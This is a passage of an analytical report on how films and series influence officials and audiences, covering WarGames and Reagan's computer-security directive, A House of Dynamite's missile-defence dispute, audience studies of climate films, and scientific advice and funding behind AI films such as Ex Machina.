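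Craig concedes that the United States still placed new Pershing missiles in Europe after the broadcast, and Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. The deployment doesn't rule out that the film influenced him, because Reagan thought the missiles would push the Soviets back into negotiations. The film may well have made nuclear war more vivid to him, and Craig quotes him comparing the Pentagon briefing with it. But the documents don't show that it changed a decision, only that it affected his mood.

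### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war.

The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had expert help. *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), an online discussion of the film, attributes the film's accuracy partly to advice from Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the military. Ware had been worried about computer security for more than a decade, according to /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*.

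Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. The journalist Kaplan (2016), who has written a history of cyberwar, reports that Reagan asked at a White House meeting a few days later whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length, while the defence experts in the room suppressed smirks, according to MEL Magazine. In Kaplan's account, Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether a break-in like the one in the film was possible.

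A week later, Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think." Government departments began exchanging memos and carrying out studies. Fifteen months after asking his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified document that was the first presidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems.

The directive followed the screening, but the claim that the screening led to it rests mainly on Kaplan's account, which appeared more than thirty years later. The War Zone and /Film both credit Kaplan, so their articles aren't independent evidence. The account is still believable because Reagan asked about exactly the weakness that the directive later addressed, and a president's question to his top general is likely to produce studies.

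It is less certain whether the government would have acted without the film. Vessey found an answer in only a week, which suggests that people in the government already knew about the problem, and they may have been planning to deal with it anyway. Papers from the spring of 1983 could show whether anyone was already drafting such a policy. Without them, the most likely conclusion is that the film brought a known problem to the president's attention and sped up the response.

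Ware's advice may have mattered more with Reagan than with most viewers, because Reagan could ask an expert whether the story was realistic. If the hacking had been impossible, Vessey could have said so, and the matter would probably have ended there. But advisers don't control how officials respond to a warning, and the directive also raised concerns about how much oversight of databases it might give the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

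### *A House of Dynamite* and a disputed figure

In both earlier cases, the government acknowledged the danger, at least after a president asked. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), directed by Kathryn Bigelow and written by Noah Oppenheim, officials have minutes to respond to a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago. Interceptors launched from Alaska fail to stop it. The fictional defence secretary complains that a $50 billion system has only a 50% chance of working, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*.

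The Missile Defense Agency, which is responsible for the real interceptors, disagreed. In an internal memo of 16 October 2025, revealed by Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025), the agency stated that the interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the film came up, as The Japan Times (2025) also reported. According to The Washington Times (2025), the agency accepted that the interceptors' failure made for compelling drama, but argued that real tests "tell a vastly different story".

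Bigelow and Oppenheim avoided formal cooperation with the Pentagon to stay independent and instead worked with several technical advisers and former officials, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Memo Challenges Netflix Thriller’s Missile-Defense Portrayal as Bigelow, Experts Push Back*. Oppenheim replied to the Pentagon's memo, "What we show in the movie is accurate," quoted in Briefly's *A House of Dynamite writer 'respectfully disagrees' with Pentagon's complaints*.

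Some outside experts and politicians sided with the film. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, the physicist Grego (2025) wrote that the short answer to who was right was "the movie", although the full answer was more nuanced. She also told Bloomberg that a single missile was arguably the most straightforward threat the missile defence system might face. Senator Edward Markey's office wrote in a letter that the film was consistent with the public record. Neither Grego nor Markey is neutral. Grego works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised American missile defence, and Markey has long supported arms control.

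The figures differ largely because they cover different tests. During the Obama administration, a Pentagon official said one version of the interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that hits the incoming warhead, was "batting at about .500", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Phil Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, counted two successes in five tests, or 40%, in comments published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency's figure of 100% leaves out those earlier failures. Leaving them out would be reasonable if engineers had since fixed the faults, but the later successes could also be luck.

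A perfect test record is weak evidence that an interceptor is reliable if there were few tests. An interceptor that works half the time would have about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of passing four out of four tests, and one that works 70% of the time would have a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Real attacks may also be harder to stop than test targets because, as Coyle points out, an enemy can use decoys.

The number of interceptors matters too. If each had a 50% chance of hitting and their failures were unrelated, two would both miss 25% of the time and four would all miss about 6% of the time. A shared design fault would make it more likely that all of them miss. The film's disaster is credible given the hit rate it uses, but how typical it is depends on how many interceptors the military would fire.

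When the evidence is disputed, the responsible agency's account is not enough to judge a film's accuracy. If the Missile Defense Agency had advised the film, it would presumably have asked for a higher figure, while Grego would probably have left the line alone, and each could have cited real tests. A writer who hears from only one adviser may not learn of the dispute. The film could have included both sides in two lines, with one official citing the recent successes and another the earlier failures.

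There appears to be no published study of the film's audience, so nobody knows how many viewers now believe that missile defence works only about half the time. Officials noticed the film, which led to an internal memo and a senator's letter within weeks, but neither shows that it has changed policy.

### Why influence on officials is easy to exaggerate

Filmmakers can use a film about a public danger to try to change the opinions of millions of people or of a few decision-makers. Surveys can measure a film's effect on the public, but a single official has no comparison group. Reagan watched WarGames on the weekend of 4 June 1983, for example, and nobody can observe what he would have thought or done if he hadn't seen it.

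The evidence is mostly diaries, memoirs and colleagues' recollections, often from people who benefit from saying that a film had an effect. Film-makers and advisers would like to have changed history, and a politician can use a film to explain a decision that had duller or more awkward reasons. That possibility is one of the doubts about Hancock's claim.

People also remember coincidences and forget the films that led to nothing. Suppose senior officials watched 1,000 films about public dangers over several decades, and 2% of these happened to come shortly before a decision on the same subject. That would produce 20 impressive anecdotes even if no film had influenced anyone, and nobody would write about the other 980 screenings.

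An anecdote about a film influencing an official is more convincing when someone recorded it at the time, the official asked for something specific, and the later decision matches that request. The story about *WarGames* meets the last two conditions fairly well. The story about *The Day After* meets only the first, and the record from the time suggests that Reagan took the film as support for the policy he already had.

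Influencing officials is still worth trying, because one president can do more about computer security than millions of worried viewers. But an organisation that pays for advice in the hope of reaching an official does not know how likely it is to succeed. It could estimate this better by keeping a list of every official known to have watched its films, including those who did nothing afterwards.

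## Climate films and series

Twenty-one years after *The Day After*, the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) gave researchers another chance to question a huge audience. In the film, global warming melts polar ice and shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. Tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), a study from a German climate institute, estimates that 70 to 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September 2004.

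Michael Molitor, the main science consultant on *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), had worked on climate change for 23 years. According to *The Long Melt* (2015), he thought the film could do more good than all the scientific work and congressional testimony on the subject combined. The article also cites a finding that the film generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the UN's climate science panel.

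Reusswig and colleagues listed 13 things the film implies and compared each with the evidence. Of the eight about the climate itself, four are true, including that humans are changing the climate and that polar ice will melt. Scientists disagreed about a fifth, whether the current could shut down, but couldn't rule it out. The ice age, the giant storm surges and the sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit are false or very improbable, and these three provide most of the film's spectacle.

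### Four studies of one film

Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs a Yale program on climate communication, ran two nationally representative surveys for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). He ran the first a week before *The Day After Tomorrow* was released and the second four weeks later. He included extra viewers in the second survey to compare them with people who hadn't seen the film.

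The European researchers surveyed people at cinemas. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a team in Norwich, England, gave filmgoers almost identical questionnaires before and after the film. Reusswig and colleagues did the same in six German cities. A Cambridge team led by Andrew Balmford also surveyed British filmgoers but questioned some before the film and others afterwards, according to the blog post *Hollywood and Climate Change*.

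| Study | People compared | Concern or willingness to act | Beliefs about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Viewers and non-viewers | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Viewers more likely to expect extreme weather and a new ice age |
| Norwich | 301 viewers, before and after | Concern up from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Expected chance of experiencing climate change down from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |
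| Germany | 1,118 viewers, before and after | Willingness to act did not fall | Share calling climate change "very probable" down from 41.8% to 25.7% |
| Cambridge team | Different viewers before and after | Viewers readier to spend money on cutting emissions | Viewers less likely to understand the science |

The American results are the most favourable to the film but also the most exposed to selection bias, because people who already worried about the climate may have been keener to see it. In his essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that the differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors, but these don't fully capture interest in the climate. In Norwich, only 5% of filmgoers said they came out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. If American audiences were similar, selection would explain little of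 the differences. But in Germany, 36% gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming.

Selection is a poor explanation for one of the American results. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. Before the film's publicity began, few people are likely to have believed that warming could cause an ice age, so many viewers probably got the idea from the film. If so, the film taught them about a real scientific concern over ocean currents but also gave them a false idea of what would follow.

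Even a large effect on viewers can hardly change national opinion if most people don't see the film. Leiserowitz estimates that 10% of Americans saw it. If the film caused the whole 11-point gap in concern, it would have raised the national figure by only about 1 point (0.10 × 11). Most opinion polls couldn't detect a change that small, although it would amount to roughly 3 million people.

Both European studies compared the same people before and after the film, rather than viewers with a different group, and both found smaller or less welcome changes. In Norwich, 61% of people rated their concern about climate change the same after the film as before, 26% rated it higher and 12% lower. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, even though the film is about neither, so part of the effect may have been a general unease about the environment.

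The German result surprised the researchers, who had expected the film to make climate change seem more likely. Half of the 461 people who had called it "very probable" moved down to "rather probable", but only 17 moved to one of the two "improbable" answers. The researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group. However, the participants knew that a climate institute was running the survey, and anyone who wanted to please the researchers would probably have given a higher answer after the film.

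Reusswig and colleagues think the film clashed with what people had learned from the news. Most Germans expected slow warming that would mainly harm distant countries, but the film showed sudden cold in rich ones. Only about 10% of viewers dismissed it as pure fiction, and about 80% thought it exaggerated something scientifically sound. Viewers who took it seriously but couldn't tell which parts were sound may have become less certain about climate change as a whole.

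### When concern rises and understanding falls

The Cambridge team asked people how they would spend a sum such as $1,000. Those who had seen the film wanted to put more of it towards reducing greenhouse gases, but they were also less likely to understand the science correctly. Balmford and his colleagues concluded that the film had raised concern "at the price of reducing public understanding". *Hollywood and Climate Change* points out that people may be more generous with imaginary money than with their own. That weakens the finding about willingness to pay but not the one about understanding.

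The Norwich study shows a similar confusion. After the film, people thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes, although it was already under way. Yet they gave the sudden change shown on screen, which scientists considered impossible or very unlikely, an average likelihood of 4.34 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain).

Lowe and colleagues also asked viewers what had caused the disaster in the film. Most (83%) correctly named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic. Viewers could give more than one answer, but only 30% mentioned greenhouse gases, and 16% blamed damage to the ozone layer. They had learned the unusual mechanism that drives the plot better than the cause people can act on.

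Kirby worried that audiences accept science on screen as fact when a film looks realistic. Lowe and colleagues think their results contradict him, because most viewers recognised *The Day After Tomorrow* as fiction. But viewers can know that a film is fiction without knowing which parts are invented. One man said "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if he had known. An adviser could have helped him by making sure that a character, or a website promoted with the film, explained which science was real.

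It is reasonable to argue that some errors are acceptable if a film makes viewers more concerned. Someone who supports cutting emissions because they fear an ice age supports the same policy as someone who fears heatwaves. The German viewers became less certain about climate change, but 82% thought the film's message was to protect the climate and avoid a disaster. The share who considered climate measures expensive but necessary rose from 62% to 71%. Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* quotes Leiserowitz saying that viewers "actually did learn some important new ideas". He believes the film affected American opinion more than Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* because many more people saw it.

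This argument is much weaker when people need the facts to protect themselves. A family that expects cold won't prepare for a heatwave. Errors also give opponents something to attack, and a viewer who later learns that the ice age was nonsense may doubt the rest of it too. None of the four studies tested whether viewers reacted this way.

Concern also does little if people don't know how to act on it. In Norwich, 44% said they would try to do more for the climate than they already did, while 15% wanted to do something but didn't know enough. One woman said she wanted to act but "didn't quite know" what she could do. Howell (2011) notes in *Lights, camera … action?* that none of the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* checked whether viewers did anything as a result of seeing it.

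### How long the effects lasted

The Norwich team held focus groups a month after the film. People said they had become more aware of environmental problems, and one reported recycling more, but the participants' sense of urgency had faded. This is weak evidence because only 11 people took part.

In Germany, the researchers telephoned viewers about four weeks after the film and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. These viewers still thought climate change less likely than they had before the film, though their answers had moved partway back. The two studies raise the possibility that doubts about the science last longer than the motivation to act, but their samples are too small and too different to establish this.

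Leiserowitz surveyed Americans again four months after the release, but his essay doesn't report the results. It also describes a study of six websites about global warming, which found that extra traffic began 10 days before the film opened and ended 19 days after. Two scientific organisations didn't launch their pages about the film until its release date, so they missed the first week of public interest. An adviser who wants to correct a film's errors should have the explanation ready before the publicity starts.

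Howell followed viewers for longer in her study of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), which mixes documentary footage with a fictional frame. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the devastated world of 2055 who watches recordings from 2008 and asks why nobody acted. At a cinema in Edinburgh, 241 people filled in questionnaires before and after the film, and 162 of them completed another 10 to 14 weeks later. Immediately after the film, viewers felt more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something. Both gains had disappeared by the final survey.

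This audience had little room to become more concerned. Before the film, 82% were already "very concerned" about climate change, and 36% were active in a group that campaigned about it. Afterwards, 83% were "very concerned", an increase that could be due to chance. But when Howell asked directly whether their concern had increased, 83% said yes. Some may have become more worried but had already chosen the highest answer before the film. Howell warns that others may have said yes because they wanted to give credit to a film whose aims they shared.

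According to Howell, the film led some viewers to act, even though their attitudes had returned to where they started. A brief rise in motivation can have a lasting effect if someone uses it to insulate a house or join a group. Such steps depend on circumstances, and viewers in rented homes said they could do little about energy efficiency.

### *Don't Look Up* and political division

In *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth and can't get politicians or television hosts to take it seriously. The film is a satire about climate change, but its science adviser, Amy Mainzer, is an astronomer who led a NASA mission to find asteroids and comets. She could check how astronomers would discover a comet and calculate its path. The film leaves the comparison with climate change to the audience, so she had much less to correct there. Any effect the film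 had on opinions about climate change is therefore very weak evidence of the value of her advice.

A comet is an imperfect analogy for climate change. It strikes on a known date and could in principle be stopped by one successful mission, whereas climate change does its damage over decades and stopping it takes changes throughout the economy. A viewer could find the astronomers' predicament infuriating and still learn nothing about emissions.

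*Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* (Marshall and Lu), from the climate communication group Potential Energy, reports that the film was streamed for 150 million hours in a single week, equivalent to about 65 million complete viewings. It also gives results from a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. Democrats who had watched the film were 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate change, independents were 9% more supportive, and Republicans were 15% less supportive.

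If the film caused these differences, its average effect would depend heavily on who watched. Suppose that half of its American viewers were Democrats, 30% were independents and 20% were Republicans, and that the figures are percentage points:

average change = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 − 0.2 × 15 = 0.2 points

If a study reported only the average, the film would appear to have had no effect, even though it had pushed two groups strongly in opposite directions. With equal numbers from each group, average support would fall by almost 2 points.

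*Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* (Merry and Payne) reports more hopeful results. Merry and Payne surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022, a few months after the film's release. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Democrats and Republicans.

The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. A Republican who felt mocked by the film is unlikely to have been absorbed in it. If a fifth of Republican viewers were absorbed and became more supportive of climate action, while the rest were irritated and became less supportive, average support among Republican viewers would still have fallen.

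Neither survey proves that the film changed anyone's mind, because people decided for themselves whether to watch it. Selection bias could even have worked in opposite directions in different groups. Republicans who chose a film about climate change might already have been unusually concerned, in which case the 15% would understate a backlash. Or they might have watched it to see what the other side was saying, and could have opposed climate action from the start. People who already agree with a satire probably enjoy it more, so their attitudes may explain their absorption in the film instead of the other way round.

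Chance is also a concern when researchers divide a survey by party, because each group is smaller than the full sample. Suppose 800 of the 2,700 respondents were Republicans and a quarter of those had seen the film. The margin of error on the difference between the 200 viewers and 600 non-viewers would be about 8 percentage points. A 15-point difference would probably not be due to chance, but a 9-point difference would only just exceed that margin, and a 1-point difference would be well within it.

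Experiments on climate messages can also miss a backlash if they recruit few Republicans. UIC Today's *Bringing people together on climate change* describes a study in which 624 people watched climate videos in a laboratory. About 60% of them were Democrats and only 9%, or about 56 people, were Republicans. Of the 1,391 who watched online, 27%, or about 375 people, were Republicans, which makes the online sample much better for finding out whether a message divides its audience.

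Responses to *Don't Look Up* may also depend on what people see alongside it. Rare, a conservation non-profit, found that people who had watched the film were far more likely to support climate action if they also watched a climate video with its star, Leonardo DiCaprio, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *America is moving backward on climate. Here's how Hollywood can help* (2025). The video made explicit what the film only implied. But the video may have worked as an ordinary advertisement would, so the study is better evidence for the video's effect than for the film's.

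### A heatwave in *Grey's Anatomy*

Rare next studied a much more realistic story, a two-part *Grey's Anatomy* storyline that ended in March 2025. A record heatwave hits Seattle and overwhelms the hospital. Patients arrive with heatstroke, pregnant women go into early labour, and the emergency room runs out of ice. The writers based the storyline on the 2021 heatwave in the north-west of the United States and Canada, which killed about 1,400 people. One doctor in the show says that violent crime rises with the temperature, and the Los Angeles Times found research linking hot weather to gun violence.

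Several organisations helped bring the storyline about. Adam Umhoefer, who works at the charitable arm of a large talent agency, heard from a friend in the writers' room that the writers wanted to tell a climate story. He introduced them to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with a program that advises studios. The Los Angeles Times suggests the storyline might not have happened without him. But the previous season had ended with a huge wildfire that the writers already wanted to follow up, and the series had based an earlier episode on the same heatwave, according to Nexus Media News. The advisers may therefore deserve more credit for the storyline's details than for its subject.

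Rare surveyed 3,600 people, showing some the first heatwave episode and others an unrelated episode of the series. If Rare assigned the episodes at random, this design avoids the selection bias in the *Don't Look Up* surveys. It also holds constant the cast, the hospital and most of what makes the series enjoyable. Like the medical studies, it measures the effect of the story rather than the effect of the advice.

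Anirudh Tiwathia of Rare said in June 2025 that people who saw the heatwave episode came away more concerned about extreme heat and better informed about it. He was still checking whether the effects lasted several weeks. By April 2026, the Television Academy's *From Script to Significance* (2026), which describes an event with Rare, said that the episode had helped people remember life-saving actions "long after watching". The description is promotional and gives neither a number of weeks nor the size of the effect. It is encouraging, but not detailed enough to compare the episode with the *Grey's Anatomy* storyline about HIV, for which KFF published exact figures.

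Even without figures, the results differ from those for *The Day After Tomorrow*, which raised concern but confused people about the science. This episode appears to have raised both concern and knowledge. Balmford's team had wondered whether a dramatic story could be more accurate without losing its appeal. A heatwave is easier to dramatize accurately than a change in ocean currents, because a realistic heatwave is already dangerous enough to fill a hospital.

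Some participants also watched a social media video that repeated the health advice. Action for the Climate Emergency, a campaign group, had paid influencers to make 21 videos linked to the storyline, and Rare tested four of them. The Los Angeles Times reported only that people who also saw a video might turn out to be even better informed. The comparison will be useful to anyone who pays for advice to writers, because a campaign group can make its own video without persuading a writer to change the script, and the video might also reach people who never watch the series.

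Action for the Climate Emergency found in its own survey that social media users who had seen its videos understood the links between heat, health and global warming better than typical *Grey's Anatomy* viewers did. This is weak evidence that the videos taught them anything, since people who follow a gardener or an artist online may have known more to begin with.

Advocates also cite the popularity of the series as proof that climate storylines don't put viewers off, but the viewing figures cover the whole series. albert's *Grey's Anatomy (2024)* reports that Americans streamed 3.9 billion minutes of it in April 2025. At about 42 minutes an episode, that is some 93 million viewings, spread over more than 400 episodes, nearly all about other subjects. The total therefore gives almost no indication of how many people watched the heatwave storyline, or whether they liked it.

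An earlier Rare study, *Small Screen, Big Impact* (Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues), found that an episode of *Madam Secretary* increased support for government action on climate change, and that many of the changes in attitude were still present two weeks later. Two weeks is longer than most experiments on stories last, but the effect could easily have disappeared by the tenth week, as it had for Howell's viewers.

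The USC Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* reports that viewers of *Extrapolations*, an Apple TV+ series set in a future damaged by climate change, felt that the series had shaped what they knew and thought about the climate, and that it inspired some of them to act. But viewers can sincerely feel that a film has changed them even when their answers to the same question before and after it are almost identical, as the Edinburgh audience showed.

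### Counting mentions of climate change

Most films and series don't mention climate change, and campaigners have tried to measure how many do. A film passes Good Energy's test, the Climate Reality Check, if climate change exists in its world and a character knows about it. The test applies only to stories where climate change could reasonably come up, which excludes period dramas and fantasies set on other worlds. In 2026, 5 of the 16 eligible Oscar nominees (31%) passed. With so few films, two more passes would have raised the figure to 44% and two fewer would have lowered it to 19%, so a change from one year to the next may mean little.

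Nearly 90% of films in a larger sample failed the test, according to NYU's *Is cinema ignoring the climate?*. A film can pass with a slight reference, such as a character mentioning "the hottest summer on record", so the test is easy to apply and easy for a writer to satisfy. The low pass rate is striking because it means most films don't include even one such line.

*A Glaring Absence* (Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal, 2022) is the Norman Lear Center study whose count of climate terms Good Energy used in its guide. It searched film and television scripts from 2016 to 2020 for 36 terms and found at least one in about 1,050 scripts, or 2.8%. Only 0.6% of all the scripts searched, or about 225, used the words "climate change". The terms included solar panels and fracking, so a script could count just for mentioning panels on a character's roof.

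The USC Norman Lear Center also examined the context in which scripts used these words. Stories that mentioned extreme weather linked it to climate change only 10% of the time. When stories mentioned climate change, they mentioned the fossil fuel industry 12% of the time and individual action 8% of the time. These figures are more useful to an adviser than the headline number because they show what is missing from stories that already include the subject. For example, a writer whose script includes a hurricane needs to add only a sentence to explain why hurricanes are changing.

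Neither the test nor the script count measures accuracy. *The Day After Tomorrow* would pass the Climate Reality Check, since its hero warns politicians about global warming in one of the first scenes. The USC count would include a script in which a character calls climate change a hoax, but it might leave out a careful story about a failed harvest if nobody in it used one of the 36 terms.

Mentions can still matter, since cultivation theory suggests that if almost no one on screen talks about the climate, viewers may come to think that almost no one in real life does either. According to Nexus Media News, Good Energy wants half of all film and television scripts to touch on the climate crisis by 2027. That would be about 18 times the share in the USC count. Writers could reach that target with passing remarks, which might make the subject seem more normal to the public without helping people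 understand it better.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have to write down what each story implies about the climate and compare it with the evidence, as Reusswig and colleagues did for one film. They would also need to give more weight to the claims most central to the plot. Otherwise a film could score well for details such as melting ice caps even if its plot led viewers to expect an ice age.

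## Who advises films and series about AI

The fullest account of an AI researcher advising a film concerns *Ex Machina* (2015). The researcher influenced the film most before the script existed. In the film, Caleb, a young programmer at a search company, spends a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan. Nathan has built a humanoid robot, Ava, and wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious.

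Alex Garland, the writer and director of *Ex Machina*, recalled in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that a friend who knew a lot about neuroscience believed a machine could never be conscious. Garland disliked the idea but didn't know enough to dispute it, so he began reading about AI. He came across *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, in which Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, tries to explain consciousness in physical terms. Garland had the idea for the film while working through the arguments of Shanahan and others like him.

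### What the advisers changed in *Ex Machina*

Garland regretted never having had the science of an earlier film, *Sunshine*, properly checked. This time he sent the script to Shanahan and "a couple of other people" who could challenge it. He emailed Shanahan out of the blue, and they met for lunch.

In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan estimated that the script was 95% finished when he first saw it and remembered fixing only a few phrases. He wasn't sure he had ever officially been the scientific adviser. Smith's *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina* quotes him giving much the same account when the film came out. He thought his main influence had been through his book.

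The most important correction on record concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. One of Garland's readers pointed out that Caleb can see that Ava is a robot, which breaks the rules of the test. In response, Garland wrote a speech for Nathan, who says in the finished film that they are well past the Turing test. Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will feel that Ava is conscious while knowing she is a machine.

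The correction removed a mistake and clarified the film's central question. Garland didn't say who suggested the correction, but it probably wasn't Shanahan. Shanahan called Nathan's answer one of his favourite lines, named the idea the "Garland test", and said he'd had no input on how the test develops.

Shanahan lost his one known argument with Garland. Near the end of *Ex Machina*, Ava escapes from her room and smiles when nobody is watching. After seeing an early cut, Shanahan told Garland to remove the smile because it was "too human". Garland kept it, Shanahan thinks, because a private smile suggests that Ava is conscious in the way people are.

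Garland also dropped a scripted shot of the world as Ava perceives it, full of sound waves and facial recognition data and "utterly alien". Shanahan saw a rough version and believes the finished shot would have made viewers less sure that her mind resembles a human one. These two decisions probably affected what the film implies about machine minds more than any phrase Shanahan corrected. But neither was a factual error, since nobody knows what a conscious machine would be like. Garland therefore had much less reason to defer to an expert on them than on the rules of the Turing test.

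Some accurate details were hard to believe. One person involved in financing the film doubted that a company could collect data about people through their mobile phones, as Nathan does to train Ava. Garland was amazed that anyone could accept a walking, talking robot but not this kind of data collection. Edward Snowden's leaks then revealed government surveillance on a scale that surprised even Garland.

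Garland also expected some viewers to check the film closely. He gave Shanahan a window on one of Caleb's computer screens to fill with code, and Shanahan wrote a working program that calculates prime numbers and uses them to print his book's ISBN. Viewers found it within about a day of the film appearing on a file-sharing network, and some criticised his coding style.

Shanahan admired *Ex Machina*, especially the doubt it leaves about whether Ava is conscious, but he didn't regard it as a forecast. He pointed out that advanced AI might have no body, and that films portray AI as humanlike and hostile because that makes a better story. He told Smith that if a director asked him for an idea, he might suggest a film about the struggles of AI researchers. He also wanted films to show AI "in a positive light", as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where humans and intelligent machines live in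 harmony.

He has since advised on *Elegy*, Nick Payne's play at the Donmar Warehouse in London, in which doctors can cure a disease like dementia but the patient loses many memories. No later film about AI appears to have such a detailed record of what its advisers said and how the director used their advice.

### Who pays for stories about AI

Several organisations now try to influence stories about AI more systematically, by funding advice, running workshops or commissioning films themselves.

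| Effort | Who pays | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Future of Life Institute | A short film about autonomous weapons |
| Hollywood, Health & Society's work on AI and nuclear weapons | Future of Life Institute, $170,000 (grant published 2023) | Outreach to writers |
| AI Narrative Project | Future of Life Institute, $250,000 (grant published 2026) | None announced with the grant |
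| AI on Screen | Google | *Sweetwater*, a short film, and a second film, *Lucid*, in progress at its premiere |
| Stories for the Future (2024) | Stanford University | Four short pieces of writing |
| Plausible Studios | Not disclosed | No finished productions listed |

None of these organisations appears to have published a study of what audiences believed after seeing the films or series it helped with. Most of them have had few or no such projects released.

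The Future of Life Institute gave Hollywood, Health & Society a grant for stories about AI. According to the institute's *University of Southern California* (2023), the grant was meant to educate people about irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and to encourage positive visions of a future with responsible AI. It also covered the risks of nuclear weapons. The institute also helped launch the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition, which asked for pilot scripts set in a positive future that included the beneficial use of AI.

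At Hollywood, Health & Society's ten-year average, $170,000 would correspond to about 32 consultations and 22 aired storylines. The grant probably led to far fewer about AI, because it had other purposes and the average comes mostly from health, a subject on which hospital dramas need advice every week.

The second grant went to a project led by Romain Vakilitabar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists the project's aims as democratising discussion of AI and getting storytellers "to cover AI safety in mass media". The project's collaborators include PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange. It could achieve that last aim by getting AI safety mentioned more often, even in inaccurate stories, just as a film can pass the Climate Reality Check with a single line.

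The institute had more control over *Slaughterbots* because it made the film itself, working with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the story, a company unveils tiny drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers use them to murder politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to warn viewers that the underlying technology already exists. Campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2017.

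Russell didn't have to worry about a director overruling him. But his appearance in the film may have made the more speculative parts of the story seem as well established as the rest. Software could already recognise faces in 2017, and small drones could already carry explosives. The speculative parts were that attackers could get hold of huge swarms and that cities would have no defence against them. Millions of people have watched the film online, but that doesn't show how many of them could tell which parts were speculative.

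The Future of Life Institute also devoted an episode of its podcast to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about AI risk. On the episode, Shepherd discussed how to use humour and get feedback on a script.

Google funds films about AI. In 2025 it started AI on Screen with Range Media Partners, a talent management and production company. Google's announcement, *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, describes a plan to commission short films over 18 months and develop some of them into features. Google promises film-makers help with development and production, but the announcement doesn't mention scientific advisers.

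Michael Keaton directed the first film, *Sweetwater*, from a script by his son, and plays a man who visits his childhood home and finds a holographic AI version of his dead mother. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* describes a screening in New York, followed by a discussion of grief and the growing practice of recreating dead relatives with AI. *Lucid*, about a couple with a dream-sharing device, was still to come.

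Plausible Studios is a collective of writers that creates stories about AI futures and advises other productions. It says its members have worked in machine learning research, forecasting, policy analysis and journalism. That mix would suit AI stories, whose writers need to know about institutions as well as software. However, the collective's website doesn't name its members, so a producer can't judge their expertise from it.

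### Stanford's ban on threats and persons

In summer 2024, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI brought together five film-makers and six researchers, one of them from the AI company Anthropic. Each scene they wrote had to include AI but could not be about "the personhood of AI or AI as a threat" (Levent, 2025, *Stories for the Future 2024*).

The organisers thought film-makers kept telling the same story. Levent, who led the workshop, argues that *Her*, *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* all set humans against a humanlike machine, and that such films influence research and policy. She cites policymakers who brought up *The Terminator* in 2012 while debating autonomous weapons.

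Each researcher at the workshop brought a paper as the starting point for a scene, and most worked with a film-maker. They listed the direct effects the research might have on society, then the consequences of those effects. They chose one consequence, built a world around it, and had 40 minutes to write a three-page scene. John Thickstun, for example, had co-written a paper on watermarks, hidden signals that let people identify AI-written text. He and the film-maker Sophie Barthes imagined a company analyst in 2124 who finds a document that has no watermark because a person wrote it without help.

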